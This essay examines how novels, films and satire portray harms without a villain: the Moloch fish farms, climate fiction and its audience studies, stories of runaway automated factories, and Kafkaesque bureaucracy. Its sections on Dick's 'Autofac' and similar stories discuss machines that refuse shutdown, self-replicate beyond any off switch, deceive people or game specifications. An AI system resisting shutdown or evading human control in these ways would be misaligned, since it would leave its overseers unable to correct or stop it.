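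The dates make it hard to explain villain stories as projection by Silicon Valley. *Colossus* came out in 1970 and the first *Terminator* in 1984, decades before the executives Chiang discusses began to warn about AI. It is at least as likely that the films gave those executives their fears, as Heffernan suggests.

Part of Heffernan's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone in the industry is unconsciously deceiving themselves. If an intermediate company reduces how much people blame a drug maker, an apparently autonomous machine might do the same for the firm that built it, an effect that could be tested on audiences.

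### Moloch and the fish farms

Alexander had already used personification deliberately. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he borrowed Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Ginsberg's Moloch stands for modern industrial society. Alexander made him stand for coordination failures, in which each person acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, owned by a thousand competing companies. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1. With a thousand farms polluting, nobody earns anything. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700.

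If *k* farms switch their filters off, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k*. An owner who switches off saves $300 and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $999 between them. In Alexander's telling, a farmer called Steve switches off first and earns $999. Others copy him, and once 400 filters are off he earns only $600, less than the $700 he earned when everyone filtered. He persuades everyone except a farmer called Mike to sign a pact to use filters, and Mike's refusal starts the process again.

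A conventional story would make Steve the villain, and then Mike. Blaming Moloch shifts attention to the $299 incentive, which would tempt whoever replaced them. Alexander knew that no demon was at work, but he thought that imagining the system as an agent "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent". When readers can't find anyone who wants the lake polluted, they have to look at the incentives.

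But the name doesn't suggest how to change them. A fine of $300 a month for running without a filter would make it profitable to keep the filter on, but a reader who has been thinking about an ancient god may not consider that solution.

Talk of Moloch also makes it easy to forget that some people have more power than others. Alexander's farms are identical, so no owner can do much alone. But if one company owned 400 of them, switching off one filter would save it $300 and cost it $400, because the waste would take $1 from each of its farms. It would do better to keep all 400 filters running even if nobody else did. If it polluted anyway, a regulator or a journalist would know whom to question, and blaming Moloch would excuse somebody who had a choice.

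Alexander accepted that governments can solve problems on the scale of a lake. He was more worried about competition between governments, and between whole civilisations, because no authority stands above them. He had described the problem as a god, Moloch, and his remedy was another god, a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was powerful enough to kill Moloch.

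## How has fiction depicted climate change, a slow disaster with many causes?

Climate change resembles Alexander's polluted lake on a planetary scale. Billions of people burn fuel for ordinary reasons, and each adds a tiny amount to the warming, though almost none of them want the planet to warm. Writers have produced hundreds of novels about climate change, and film-makers have made some very expensive films about it. Researchers have surveyed the films' audiences and run experiments on readers. Climate change therefore probably provides more evidence than any other harm without a single culprit about how storytellers can depict such a harm and how people respond.

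### The aftermath as the disaster

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon (2011) defines slow violence as violence that "occurs gradually and out of sight", and says people typically don't think of it as violence. His examples include climate change, deforestation and the poisons that wars leave in the ground. Nixon asks how writers can make disasters that "star nobody" compete with gripping images of burning towers and tsunamis.

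Nixon answers most fully in his reading of *Animal's People* (2007), Indra Sinha's novel about the Bhopal disaster. One night in December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from the American company Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. Estimates of the immediate deaths range from 4,000 to 15,000, and Nixon cites estimates that 100,000 residents were still suffering a quarter-century later.

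Sinha gives the leak a fairly small part, though it was sudden enough for a disaster film. His story takes place twenty years afterwards in Khaufpur, a fictional version of Bhopal, where people are still ill and still trying to bring the company's American bosses to court. The case has gone through thirteen judges, but the bosses never turn up. The novel calls their firm only the "Kampani". Nixon argues that by the end readers see the aftermath itself as the catastrophe.

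A court case in which the defendants stay away for twenty years doesn't give a novelist much conflict. Nixon says that novels about slow violence suffer from a "drama deficit", and that writers are tempted to make up for it with sentimentality or political lectures. Sinha relies instead on his narrator, Animal, a nineteen-year-old orphan who has walked on all fours since the poison twisted his spine at the age of six. Animal is a character in the tradition of the picaresque, a kind of novel from sixteenth-century Spain about foul-mouthed outcasts who live by their wits. For much of the book he cares less about justice than about losing his virginity. He is entertaining, and the reader sees what a distant firm did to him whenever he moves.

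In the terms of dyadic morality, Sinha portrays the suffering victim vividly and leaves the agent who caused the harm almost blank. This works partly because everyone in Khaufpur knows whose gas it was, and Animal's injury can be traced to one factory and one night. A farmer who loses a harvest to drought can't trace the loss to a particular power station, so a novelist who used Sinha's method for climate change would have no such link between the victim's injury and a company.

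### Does the realist novel keep the climate out?

In *The Great Derangement* (2016), Amitav Ghosh put the blame on the literary novel, partly because of how it treats probability. According to the New Statesman, he borrowed from the literary historian Franco Moretti the idea that the modern novel came into being by replacing the improbable with everyday life. In 1978 Ghosh witnessed the first tornado to hit Delhi. He later tried to use it in fiction but failed because it seemed too unlikely, according to a review in the Washington Independent Review of Books. Ghosh writes that novelists who insist on such events risk banishment from serious fiction to the "generic outhouses" of fantasy, horror and science fiction.

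Ghosh also objects to the idea, which he takes from a phrase of John Updike's, that a novel should be an "individual moral adventure". By that standard, stories about what people do collectively don't look like novels. He thinks politics has narrowed in the same way, into a matter of personal conscience.

These are separate arguments. The first explains why realist fiction leaves out tornadoes, but not why it neglects gradual warming. A rise of a fifth of a degree in a decade is dull but not improbable, and no realist convention forbids it. The argument about individuals applies to gradual warming, and it is close to Tufekci's complaint about psychological storytelling.

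Realist novels can address climate change, but they may still do so through one person's story. Schneider-Mayerson (2018), in *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, studied the readers of nineteen popular or acclaimed works, including two novels set in the present by well-known literary authors, Ian McEwan's *Solar* (2010) and Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* (2012). Both came out before Ghosh's book. Kingsolver even builds her plot on an improbable event, the arrival of a vast swarm of monarch butterflies in the mountains of Tennessee. But the story is still an individual moral adventure, in which the heroine, Dellarobia, learns some science, leaves a bad marriage and decides to go to college. Ghosh later gave up realism to write about climate change, as The New Republic's *The Disaster Novelist* recounts.

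Counting films gives a rough idea of how often fiction leaves out climate change. Weber (2024), in *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*, describes the Climate Reality Check, a test that Schneider-Mayerson devised with Good Energy, a non-profit consultancy in Los Angeles. A film passes if climate change exists in the world of its story and a character knows about it. In 2024, three of the 13 eligible Oscar nominees passed (Veltman, 2024). In 2025, only one of the 30 scripted nominees Good Energy examined passed, *The Wild Robot*, according to Froio. In 2026, five of 16 eligible films passed, or 31%, a record according to The Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026).

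The record rests on very few films. If two of the five had missed a nomination, the share would have been 21%, below the figure for 2024. The results also depend on judgement. *A record number of Oscar-nominated films acknowledge climate change this year* (Good Good Good, 2026) says *One Battle After Another* should have passed too. The bar is low, since Veltman notes that a character's silent reaction to a climate headline can be enough, and one of this year's five is *Jurassic World Rebirth*. Although the check can show that film-makers leave climate change out, it can't show whether those who include it have found a way to dramatise it.

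### Speeding it up, swapping it, spreading it out

Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) makes climate change dramatic by making it fast. Global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, storms break out around the world, and within days a new ice age begins. A climate scientist treks from Washington to New York through the snow to rescue his son. The film is right that gradual change can become abrupt once the climate passes a threshold, but a real change in the current would take decades or longer.

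The disaster's speed also lets Emmerich turn the cold into a pursuer, one that Heider and Simmel's viewers would have recognised. In one scene it chases the son and his friends down a corridor, and they slam a door on it just in time. The film barely shows the people whose emissions caused the warming. The nearest thing to a human culprit is an American vice-president who ignores the scientist's warnings, and even he apologises publicly at the end.

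In *Don't Look Up* (2021), the director Adam McKay replaces climate change with a comet. Two astronomers discover that it will hit the Earth in about six months. The president delays acting until the news suits her politically, television hosts want a lighter tone, and a technology billionaire who wants his company to mine the comet persuades the government to call off a mission to deflect it. The comet lets McKay show denial and distraction without the science that makes climate change hard to explain.

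Using a comet to represent climate change also removes the hardest part of the problem. Nobody made the comet, and nobody's job, heating or journey to work depends on it. It arrives on a known date, and one successful mission would end the danger for good. People who accept climate science still drive cars, but nobody in *Don't Look Up* needs to change how they live. McKay's film is therefore much better at showing how people respond to a warning than how they cause harm. Since no one is to blame for the comet, he has to find his villains among those who respond badly.

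Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) includes far more of the causes of climate change. Some of its more than one hundred short chapters follow Mary Murphy, who runs an international agency in Zurich that represents future generations, and Frank May, an aid worker who survives a catastrophic heatwave in India. Others are meeting minutes, essays on economics, testimony from unnamed refugees, and monologues by a photon and a carbon atom. Emissions fall without the defeat of a villain because central banks start to pay for carbon that stays in the ground, farmers change how they treat soil, and saboteurs make flying too dangerous. Engineers also slow the glaciers.

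Readers can't easily say which of these mattered most, and that fits the subject. But it also makes much of the book read like a report. Robinson plainly knew this, because he opens with the heatwave, which kills some twenty million people. He needed a sudden disaster to make readers care about the slow one. He also makes his solutions work too easily. After terrorists bring down passenger planes, airships and sailing vessels replace them with surprisingly little trouble.

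Richard Powers addressed the timescale instead. *The Overstory* (2018) follows nine people whose lives become closely connected with trees, some of them centuries old. In the first chapter, an Iowa farmer photographs the chestnut on his land from the same spot once a month, and his descendants continue for about three-quarters of a century. Flicking through the stack of photographs shows the tree growing in a few seconds, while the family's births, deaths and quarrels all happen outside the frame. This is a neat solution to Nixon's problem because it lets the reader notice, without a dramatic event, a change too slow for anyone to have watched.

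Powers uses the photographs mostly to show growth, however. The harm in the book is the felling of old forests, and a man with a chainsaw can cut down a thousand-year-old tree in an afternoon. The protesters' confrontation with the loggers is as direct as any in a thriller. The photographs would work well for showing a warming climate, but Powers doesn't need them for his conflict.

Of these works, Robinson's comes closest to telling a story about many causes, and is also the least like an ordinary novel. Emmerich and McKay reached far larger audiences by leaving out either the slowness of climate change or its many causes.

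### What audiences took away

*The Day After Tomorrow* set off a public argument before it opened. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) used the film's release to study how Americans perceived the risk of climate change, comparing adults who had seen it with adults who hadn't. Among viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. About half the viewers said the film had made them more worried, and hardly any said it had made them less worried. Viewers were also more likely to think of the climate as a system with thresholds, which is the part of the science the film gets roughly right.

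People who chose to see a film about global warming may well have been more worried already, so the film may not have caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points. Even if it did, only about one American adult in ten had seen it, so it would have changed the national figure by only about one point.

A British study suggests that speeding up climate change in a film can make its dangers less believable. Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. The film left viewers more anxious about climate change, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the science from the invention, and some of their disbelief in the film's sudden ice age seems to have extended to other extreme events.

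The main survey on novels is Schneider-Mayerson's. He recruited 161 American readers of climate fiction through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them describe the plot in their own words to show they had read the book. He also asked a random sample of 205 other workers on the site the demographic questions. Of the climate fiction readers, 72% worried about climate change "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with 57% of the random sample, and they were also more liberal. Schneider-Mayerson thinks worried people probably chose the novels, since the subject is clear from most of the back covers, though the novels may also have caused some of the worry.

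Some readers of climate fiction did learn to see a slow harm. One man wrote that *The Windup Girl*, Paolo Bacigalupi's novel about a drowning Bangkok, had taught him that a terrifying future could be a gradual loss of food, water and other basic needs rather than an apocalypse. A very conservative reader of Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* found the book unexciting, but it made him think about how small changes add up. His example was that the oceans warm by a degree a year, and so by ten degrees in ten years. That is dozens of times faster than the real rate, perhaps an understandable mistake after reading a novel about a sudden ice age.

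Only 26% of the readers' emotional responses were even remotely positive. Many readers described helplessness or guilt, which Schneider-Mayerson thinks are more likely to make people avoid the subject than act on it. Most conservative readers dismissed what they had read as exaggeration. But 48% of all respondents had talked about the book with friends or family, which may matter because most Americans who are interested in global warming rarely or never discuss it with people close to them.

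An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning what each person reads, and Schneider-Mayerson and five colleagues published one in 2020. They recruited more than 2,000 Americans, according to Weber, and divided them into three groups. One group read "In-Flight Entertainment" by Helen Simpson, in which a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk on a plane while another passenger has a heart attack. Another read "The Tamarisk Hunter", Bacigalupi's story about a future American Southwest short of water. The third read a story unrelated to the environment.

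The experiment studied people whom researchers at Yale classify as "Concerned" or "Cautious" about global warming, rather than the alarmed or the dismissive. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to believe that global warming would harm them and future generations and cause more natural disasters and poverty. The effects were small, and they were no longer statistically significant when the researchers contacted the participants again after a month.

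An effect may still have remained that was too small for the study to detect. The researchers also expect novels to have a stronger effect than short stories, though they tested only short stories. But if a film or story about the climate works like most single messages, its influence fades unless other messages repeat its point.

Part of the effect seemed to depend on how absorbed readers felt in the story and, for some beliefs, on how much they identified with the characters. This is a problem for writers who take Ghosh's advice to write less about individuals, because a story about a system with no characters to care about may be more accurate but change fewer minds. Simpson's story is encouraging because it works with only three passengers on a plane and no disaster bigger than a heart attack.

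### Who benefits when nobody is to blame?

A serious objection to praising climate stories for having no villain is that emitters, unlike Alexander's fish farmers, are not identical. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede traced nearly two-thirds of the carbon dioxide and methane that industry had released since the eighteenth century to 90 private companies and states that produced fossil fuels and cement. Governments approved the mines and pipelines. Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming with considerable accuracy from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on it for decades.

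Nixon's term "slow violence" helps explain why slow harm lacks a villain, but he also describes a coalition of oil, coal and tobacco companies that paid for lobbyists, think tanks and fake citizens' groups to keep the public unsure about the science. A notorious memo summarised the strategy as "Doubt is our product". On his account, slowness makes a harm difficult to see and also protects those who profit from delay, because the consequences arrive long after the decisions. A novel that blames warming on humanity in general would suit such companies because it leaves out their role.

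Some readers do draw that conclusion. After reading Matthew Glass's diplomatic thriller *Ultimatum*, one of Schneider-Mayerson's respondents wrote that "maybe we're the type of species that deserves it", which blames humanity as a whole rather than anyone who could be sued or voted out of office.

A writer can name the people who contributed to a harm without supposing that any of them planned it. An oil executive who reads his scientists' forecast and keeps drilling is in much the same position as Knobe's chairman, and an audience will probably blame him just as readily. But he isn't drilling in order to warm the planet. A plot in which the heroes stop the warming by exposing him would be false, because other firms would keep selling oil to the same customers.

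People did plan the campaign to cast doubt on climate change, and without it governments might have acted sooner. An accurate story about climate change could therefore include a real conspiracy to delay the response, within a much larger process that nobody designed. *Don't Look Up* depicts the conspiracy but not the larger process, which *The Ministry for the Future* handles better.

*Animal's People* shows that blame doesn't require a mastermind. The literary scholar Carrigan reads it as a novel about environmental crime, and the people of Khaufpur regard the Kampani's bosses as criminals without needing to believe that they wanted the gas to escape. In the real case, Nixon writes, the parent company had cut safety procedures and supervisory staff to save money, and its chairman and lawyers then insisted that the fault was local. Union Carbide also claimed that a disgruntled worker had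 sabotaged the tank. The company told this story about a villain to draw attention away from its own cost-cutting.

*The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2014), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is one of the nineteen works in Schneider-Mayerson's survey and openly names the contributors to climate change. Its narrator, a Chinese scholar writing a history centuries from now, blames the "carbon combustion complex", a network of industries and their allies, without attributing the collapse to any one person. Schneider-Mayerson found it the most emotionally forceful of the nineteen, and its readers reported anger as well as fear and helplessness. He notes that anger, unlike guilt or sadness, can lead people to act. But only about a dozen of his respondents had read the book, and he did not ask whom they were angry with.

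## What do stories of unstoppable factories show?

A climate novelist who wants a culprit can choose the oil companies, which profit from delay. In another group of stories, nobody profits any more. People build a system to house or supply them, and it keeps working after it has stopped serving a purpose, or after the last person who understood it has died. Writers told such stories long before *2001* or *The Terminator*, and some describe in detail how people lose control of a machine without the machine trying to take it.

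### Forgetting how the machine works

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Its designers left full directions, and their successors each mastered part of them. But the better a worker knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until nobody understood the whole Machine.

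The trouble starts with gasping sounds in the recorded music. Vashti, a lecturer, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair shortly. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. Nobody repairs the music, and in time she hears the gasp as part of the melody. People also get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending.

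This resembles the institutional drift that Vaughan found at NASA, where each damaged seal made the next one easier to accept. But NASA's engineers could have redesigned the joint, whereas nobody in Forster's story knows how to repair the Machine. People lost that knowledge as they delegated more and more, and by the time the beds fail, even a diligent committee could do little. The communication system finally breaks down everywhere at once because everyone depends on the same one.

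Forster's characters also look for a villain. After the beds fail, they decide that someone is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and they call for his death, though no such man exists. Forster himself briefly gives the story a monster in an earlier scene, when the Machine's repair equipment, the Mending Apparatus, sends out long white worms that drag Vashti's son Kuno underground and kill a woman who came to help him.

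Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), also published as *August 2026*, has no living people. An automated house in California cooks, cleans and runs baths for a family whose silhouettes a nuclear blast has left on an outside wall. In the evening, a voice asks Mrs McClellan which poem she would like. Nobody answers, so it announces that, as she has expressed no preference, it will choose one at random. The designers had evidently planned for silence only from someone who didn't mind which poem she heard.

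That night a branch breaks the kitchen window and knocks cleaning solvent onto the stove. The house fights the fire until its reserve water runs out, partly because it had been using the reserve to fill baths and wash dishes for the dead. Bradbury personifies the house throughout, giving it an old maid's nerves and voices that scream as it burns. He makes it a victim, which shows that a writer can personify a machine without making it a villain.

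### A stopping rule that nobody can trigger

In Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955), the survivors of a world war can't stop the automatic factories that supply them, whereas Forster's people die because their machine stops. The factory network began supplying the population five years earlier, at the start of the war. An Institute of Applied Cybernetics controlled it, but the war wiped out the knowledge people would need to give it new orders. The factories have since used up half a dozen basic minerals, and the survivors want to run industry themselves before the remaining resources are gone.

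Three of them begin by smashing a delivery, and the driverless truck unloads an identical one. When they put the goods back on the truck, it tips them out again. The network counts destroyed goods as still needed, so destroying them increases production, just as opening the windows in a house with a thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel.

Next, they spit out the milk and act disgusted. The truck ejects a form listing possible defects, such as "sour", "cracked" and "incorrectly labeled". Their leader, O'Neill, expects that whichever box they tick, the factory will test the milk, find nothing wrong and ignore them. So they write in the space for further comments that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a word O'Neill has just made up.

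Because the network can't interpret the word "pizzled", it sends a representative, a machine that speaks with the recorded voice of a technician who is probably dead. The representative reports that the milk meets every standard and concludes that the people must be using standards the network doesn't have. O'Neill explains that a product is pizzled if the factory makes it when nobody needs it. The representative replies that people do need milk, that the network controls all the equipment for making it, and that its original instructions call milk essential to the human diet.

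The network accepts feedback, but only about the quality of its products. Its designers provided many boxes for reporting bad milk but none for saying that people would rather make their own. The invented word gets the survivors a conversation, which the listed defects would not have done, but it can't change which reasons the network is instructed to accept.

O'Neill finally demands that the network shut down. The representative answers that it will begin to do so only when its output "merely duplicates outside production", and its samples show no outside production. The rule was a sensible precaution, because people would have starved if the factories had closed too early. But by operating, the network prevents anyone from meeting this condition, because it holds the machinery and minerals that the survivors need to produce anything much. Dick describes gaunt squatters in one ruined town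 who try anyway, nailing rubble together and growing drooping vegetables.

The designers could instead have made the factories close after a year unless an official renewed their orders. That would have solved O'Neill's problem, but if the war had killed the officials, the survivors would have lost their food supply when they most needed it. The designer of any automatic system has to decide whether it should keep running when nobody gives instructions. Continuing risks Dick's disaster and stopping risks something like Forster's, and neither story suggests how to choose between them.

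In *Autofac*, the survivors hear the answer and beat the representative to pieces with a steel pipe and a lamp. A villain-centred story might end there, but in this one a repair team carts off the remains and an identical representative comes through the door.

O'Neill then stops arguing and exploits the network's rules. The factories normally ignore one another's machines, but they will hunt down any material they lack, and both Detroit and Pittsburgh are short of tungsten. The survivors gather it from cutting tools, magnets and surgical equipment, and pile it up equidistant from both factories. The two factories' collecting machines fight over the pile, other factories join in, and all deliveries to the settlements stop.

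This is a kind of specification gaming with the roles reversed, because the people have found behaviour that the rules allow and the designers never wanted. The sabotage works, but O'Neill can't end the war he started or choose which machines survive. Thirteen months later, the settlements have ragged wheat, coarse clothes and horse-drawn carts, and O'Neill is no longer sure this is what they set out to get.

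Inside the wrecked Kansas City factory, he and his companion Morrison find a sealed level still at work. It is firing pellets across the countryside, each packed with microscopic machines that build a miniature copy of the factory. Even a working off switch in Kansas City would now leave the copies running. But the settlements have also begun to grow food and make clothes, which is the outside production that the old rule required. If the new factories inherit that rule, they might leave some goods to the settlers, but Dick ends the story without saying whether this happens.

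### One factory after ten years

Suppose a factory builds one copy of itself a year, and every copy does the same. The number of factories doubles each year, so there are 1,024 after ten years. If only the original could build copies, there would be 11. If every factory could copy itself but each copy took two years to build, there would be 32.

If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be more than a million after twenty years, but they would probably run short of materials first. If each contained 100,000 tonnes of steel, the network would need about 3.3 billion tonnes to build 32,768 new factories in the sixteenth year. The world now makes about 1.9 billion tonnes a year. Finding more ore wouldn't help for long, because each doubling uses about as much material as all the earlier ones combined. A deposit as large as everything the network had already mined would last one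 more year.

Dick took scarcity more seriously than most, since a shortage of tungsten drives his plot, but he largely ignores it in the ending. Factories that went to war over surgical tools now scatter seeds across a planet they have already stripped, and every seed will need tungsten too. The wreckage of the old network might supply the first few generations. Dick also doesn't explain where the factories get their energy, or how machines smaller than pins make every part of a factory.

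Building a factory that makes all its own parts is harder than it sounds. In 1980 a NASA study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon that would make its own microchips, but the designers thought it might be more practical to send the chips from Earth. A factory that can make everything except its chips can't replicate without a supplier, so the supplier can stop it from replicating by refusing to sell. The stories leave out such dependencies, which are among the things most likely to let people keep control of a real system.

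Frederik Pohl's story "The Waging of the Peace" treats physical limits as a joke. In the story (*Galaxy*, August 1959, according to Telltale Books' *The Waging of the Peace*), underground factories keep sending out consumer goods after a new president bans advertising. The army has to destroy the goods as they emerge, and the factories adapt to each attack. When a small party disguised as raw materials gets inside a factory and cuts off its supply, the factory learns to make products from pure force fields. No real factory could do without materials, but an adaptive system may well respond to losing one input by finding another.

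The machines in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) have adapted for so long that they no longer have a task. A spaceship crew searching for a sister ship on the planet Regis III meets swarms of tiny metal "flies". In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles describes a theory that one of the ship's scientists proposes. In this theory, an alien ship landed millions of years ago and its passengers died, but their machines survived, made modified versions of themselves and competed. The machines that won ran on sunlight. They became tiny because smaller machines need less energy, and they defeated larger rivals by acting together.

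The flies can generate electromagnetic fields powerful enough to reduce an adult to the mental state of an infant. They do this without intelligence or malice, and no single fly matters. Osawa and colleagues found that fictional AIs rarely act as a crowd, so Lem's swarm is unusual. It also poses a different control problem from Dick's autofacs, which still follow instructions that people wrote and might be able to rewrite. Evolution has replaced the flies' original instructions, so nobody can correct them.

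Hayles points out that Lem barely explained how the machines could rebuild themselves with changes. Lem's machines also evolved through millions of years of competition with rival machines and the planet's native life, so we can infer little from them about what a factory would turn into after ten years of copying itself, particularly if engineers designed it to make exact copies.

### Who speaks for the factory?

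Dick was inconsistent about how alive his factories were. The representative in *Autofac* warns that it is "fruitless to consider this receptor human" and that it can't think conceptually. Yet the narrator calls the factory "frantically eager", and Morrison thinks it hated disorder. In a 1976 note reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick wrote that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might begin to show an "instinct for survival". The plot doesn't need such an instinct, because a factory with orders to keep supplying people would repair and copy itself just to carry them out.

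Travis Beacham adapted the story for *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, an anthology series that began in 2017. In his version, the factory's representative is Alice, a customer service android played by Janelle Monáe. Alice looks like a person, whereas in Dick's story O'Neill mistakes the representative for one only briefly, in poor light. Beacham also made the survivors machines who don't know what they are. The real people died long ago, and the factory built replacements because it needed customers. The survivors' leader, Emily, brings the factory down with malicious code that she has hidden in her own mind.

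Beacham's changes turn a dispute about a form into a contest between two characters. They also introduce a deception, so the factory looks much more like a schemer than it did in 1955. One adaptation can't show why the story changed this way. An hour of television needs parts for actors, which supports the craft explanation, but Beacham may also have expected viewers to imagine a mind behind the factory however he wrote it.

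Still, Beacham's factory makes better economic sense than Dick's. Dick's network produces goods because of an old wartime order, whether or not anyone wants them. Beacham's factory can't operate without consumers, so it manufactures them. When Beacham added a schemer, he also added customers, whom most of these stories leave out.

### The missing owners and customers

In Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954), robots produce far more than anyone wants. Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in Science Fiction* (2025) notes that in a market, this would lead to bankruptcies and idle plants until supply matched demand. Pohl's government won't let the factories close, so it makes people consume the surplus. The poor have to wear out mansions and luxury cars, while the rich may live in one-room houses. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), the hero, Morey Fry, works only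 one day a week because consuming takes up the rest. EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl* explains that anyone who fails to use up his ration stamps has to accept more of them.

Morey eventually meets his consumption quota by setting his robots to consume what other robots make, which is specification gaming by a human being. Consumption was presumably once a proxy for people living well, but the robots' consumption benefits nobody. The authorities respond by correcting the proxy, apparently without cutting production. Ansible's *Frederik Pohl*, a review by the critic David Langford, mentions that the Ration Board requires robots to have "satisfaction circuits" so that their consumption won't count as waste.

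Langford calls the premise daft, and it is bad economics, but governments have kept unwanted production going by more ordinary means. From 1968 the European Community guaranteed dairy farmers a price for their butter, bought the surplus, and stored it in what newspapers later called the butter mountain. Everyone involved knew how to stop, but the policy lasted for years because farmers depended on the payments and ministers needed their votes.

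None of these people has a counterpart in *Autofac*. O'Neill has no owner to sue, no shareholders to persuade and no vote to win. Before the tungsten war, the other survivors live in neat plastic houses and receive free food and medical supplies, and some of them would surely have preferred to keep the deliveries. Yet all the settlements hand over their surgical equipment for his plan, apparently without an argument. The later browser game *Universal Paperclips*, by contrast, begins with paying customers.

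Forster was more realistic about this in 1909. Vashti and her friends like the Machine, and when Kuno warns her that it is stopping, she laughs at him. A politician who proposed to do without it would have had to defeat millions of contented users, who would have had good reason to object because most could not have survived a week without it.

Real production may also become less dependent on human customers than the butter mountain was. Some AI safety researchers have imagined automated firms that trade mainly with one another, and such firms could keep going after people stopped buying from them. They would still have legal owners, at least at first, so a court or government would know whom to order to stop.

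## What does satire show about decisions nobody seems to make?

A court can order a firm's owner to stop, but people harmed by one of the firm's decisions may never find out who made it. Franz Kafka, who worked for an accident insurance office in Prague, wrote two novels about this problem before electronic computers existed.

In *The Trial* (1925), two warders arrest Josef K., a bank official, at his lodgings. They eat his breakfast but are too junior to know the charge. The court meets in tenement attics, and nobody K. talks to has met its highest judges. A painter of the lower judges' portraits tells him that he can hope for an acquittal that the court may later cancel, or for a trial that never finishes. K. complains once, about the warders, and later finds a man flogging them for it in a storeroom at his bank, although they have the least influence over his case. K. still doesn't know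 the charge a year after the arrest, when two men stab him to death.

*The Castle* (1926) deals more with paperwork. Its hero, also called K., arrives in a village and says the Castle authorities have hired him as a land surveyor. The mayor explains that, years earlier, a department told the village to take on a surveyor. The village replied that it didn't need one, but the reply went to the wrong department, which received only an empty folder. A conscientious official there spent years trying to find out what belonged in it. The mayor says the authorities don't allow for the possibility of error. He adds that when a case has dragged on long enough, a decision sometimes appears without any official's help, as if the administration had reached it by itself.

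### Why a lawyer preferred Kafka to Orwell

When companies and governments began building large databases of personal information, journalists and judges usually compared them to Big Brother, the all-seeing dictatorship in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Privacy and Power*, the American law professor Daniel Solove (2001) argued that this was the wrong metaphor. Big Brother watches people to control them, and people who know this become afraid to speak or act freely. But much of the information in databases is dull. Many people, Solove wrote in *Why Privacy Matters Even If You Have "Nothing to Hide"*, don't mind who knows their marital status, what car they own or which hotels they stay in, and these people have little to fear if the danger is exposure.

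*The Trial* describes a danger they do face. An organisation has a file on someone and uses it to make important decisions about him, but he can't see the file, correct it or find out what it is for. Solove calls the resulting harm powerlessness, vulnerability and dehumanisation. It can happen without anyone spying on him or wishing him ill. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *We know everything about you*, Solove's later book *The Digital Person* argued that no central power is using databases to oppress people. Companies use them to look for customers, the police to look for criminals and thieves to look for identities to steal.

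Solove blames identity theft on the systems around it as well as on the thief. In the interview *Dan Solove on Privacy* (2005), he said that many privacy problems are structural and come from an "architecture of vulnerability". A thief with a stolen identity number can do little damage unless a lender accepts the number as proof of identity and a credit bureau records the unpaid loan against the victim.

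The metaphor legislators have in mind affects the remedy they choose. A legislator worried about Big Brother will try to limit surveillance and protect secrets, while one thinking of Kafka may give people a right to see and dispute their files. Most privacy laws have roughly followed the second approach, which Solove and Hartzog (2024) now think has failed. Kafka's characters often submit to authority when nobody forces them to, and then blame themselves. Solove and Hartzog expect people to behave much the same way with their data, handing it over again as soon as a law gives them control of it. They would rather restrict what organisations may do.

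Kafka is less helpful on how an ordinary office comes to behave like his court, because he never reveals whether the court has made a mistake about Josef K. or what it wants from him. An American science fiction writer wrote about a mistake that the reader can follow from desk to desk.

### From a book bill to a murder

Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) consists entirely of letters, memos and punched cards. Walter A. Child pays a book club $4.98 for Rudyard Kipling's *Kim*, but half the pages are missing, so he sends it back. The club sends him *Kidnapped*, by Robert Louis Stevenson, with a bill for another $4.98. He returns that book too and asks the club to sort things out, but its computer keeps billing him. When the collection manager threatens him with a debt collector, Child asks for an answer from a human being. From then on, each office that handles the case relies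 on the previous office's record.

| Who acts | What they have in front of them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Debt collectors | The club's record of an unpaid bill | Add charges and pass it to lawyers |
| Their lawyer | The same bill, and Child's explanation | Reasons that the club wouldn't have hired him if Child were right |
| A Chicago court | The lawyer's claim | Enters a judgment for $15.66 |
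| A civil clerk in Panduk | A card with the number 1566 | Takes it for a criminal statute and sends it to a colleague |
| Criminal records | The card, with Child's names in the wrong order | "Corrects" the number to 1567, the statute on kidnapping |
| The police | A conviction for kidnapping a child named Robert Louis Stevenson | Arrest Child at the book club, where he is asking for his $4.98 |
| A records official | The judge's question about whether the victim came to harm | Learns that Stevenson is dead and reports a killing |
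| The judge | A kidnapper whose victim died | Sentences Child to death |

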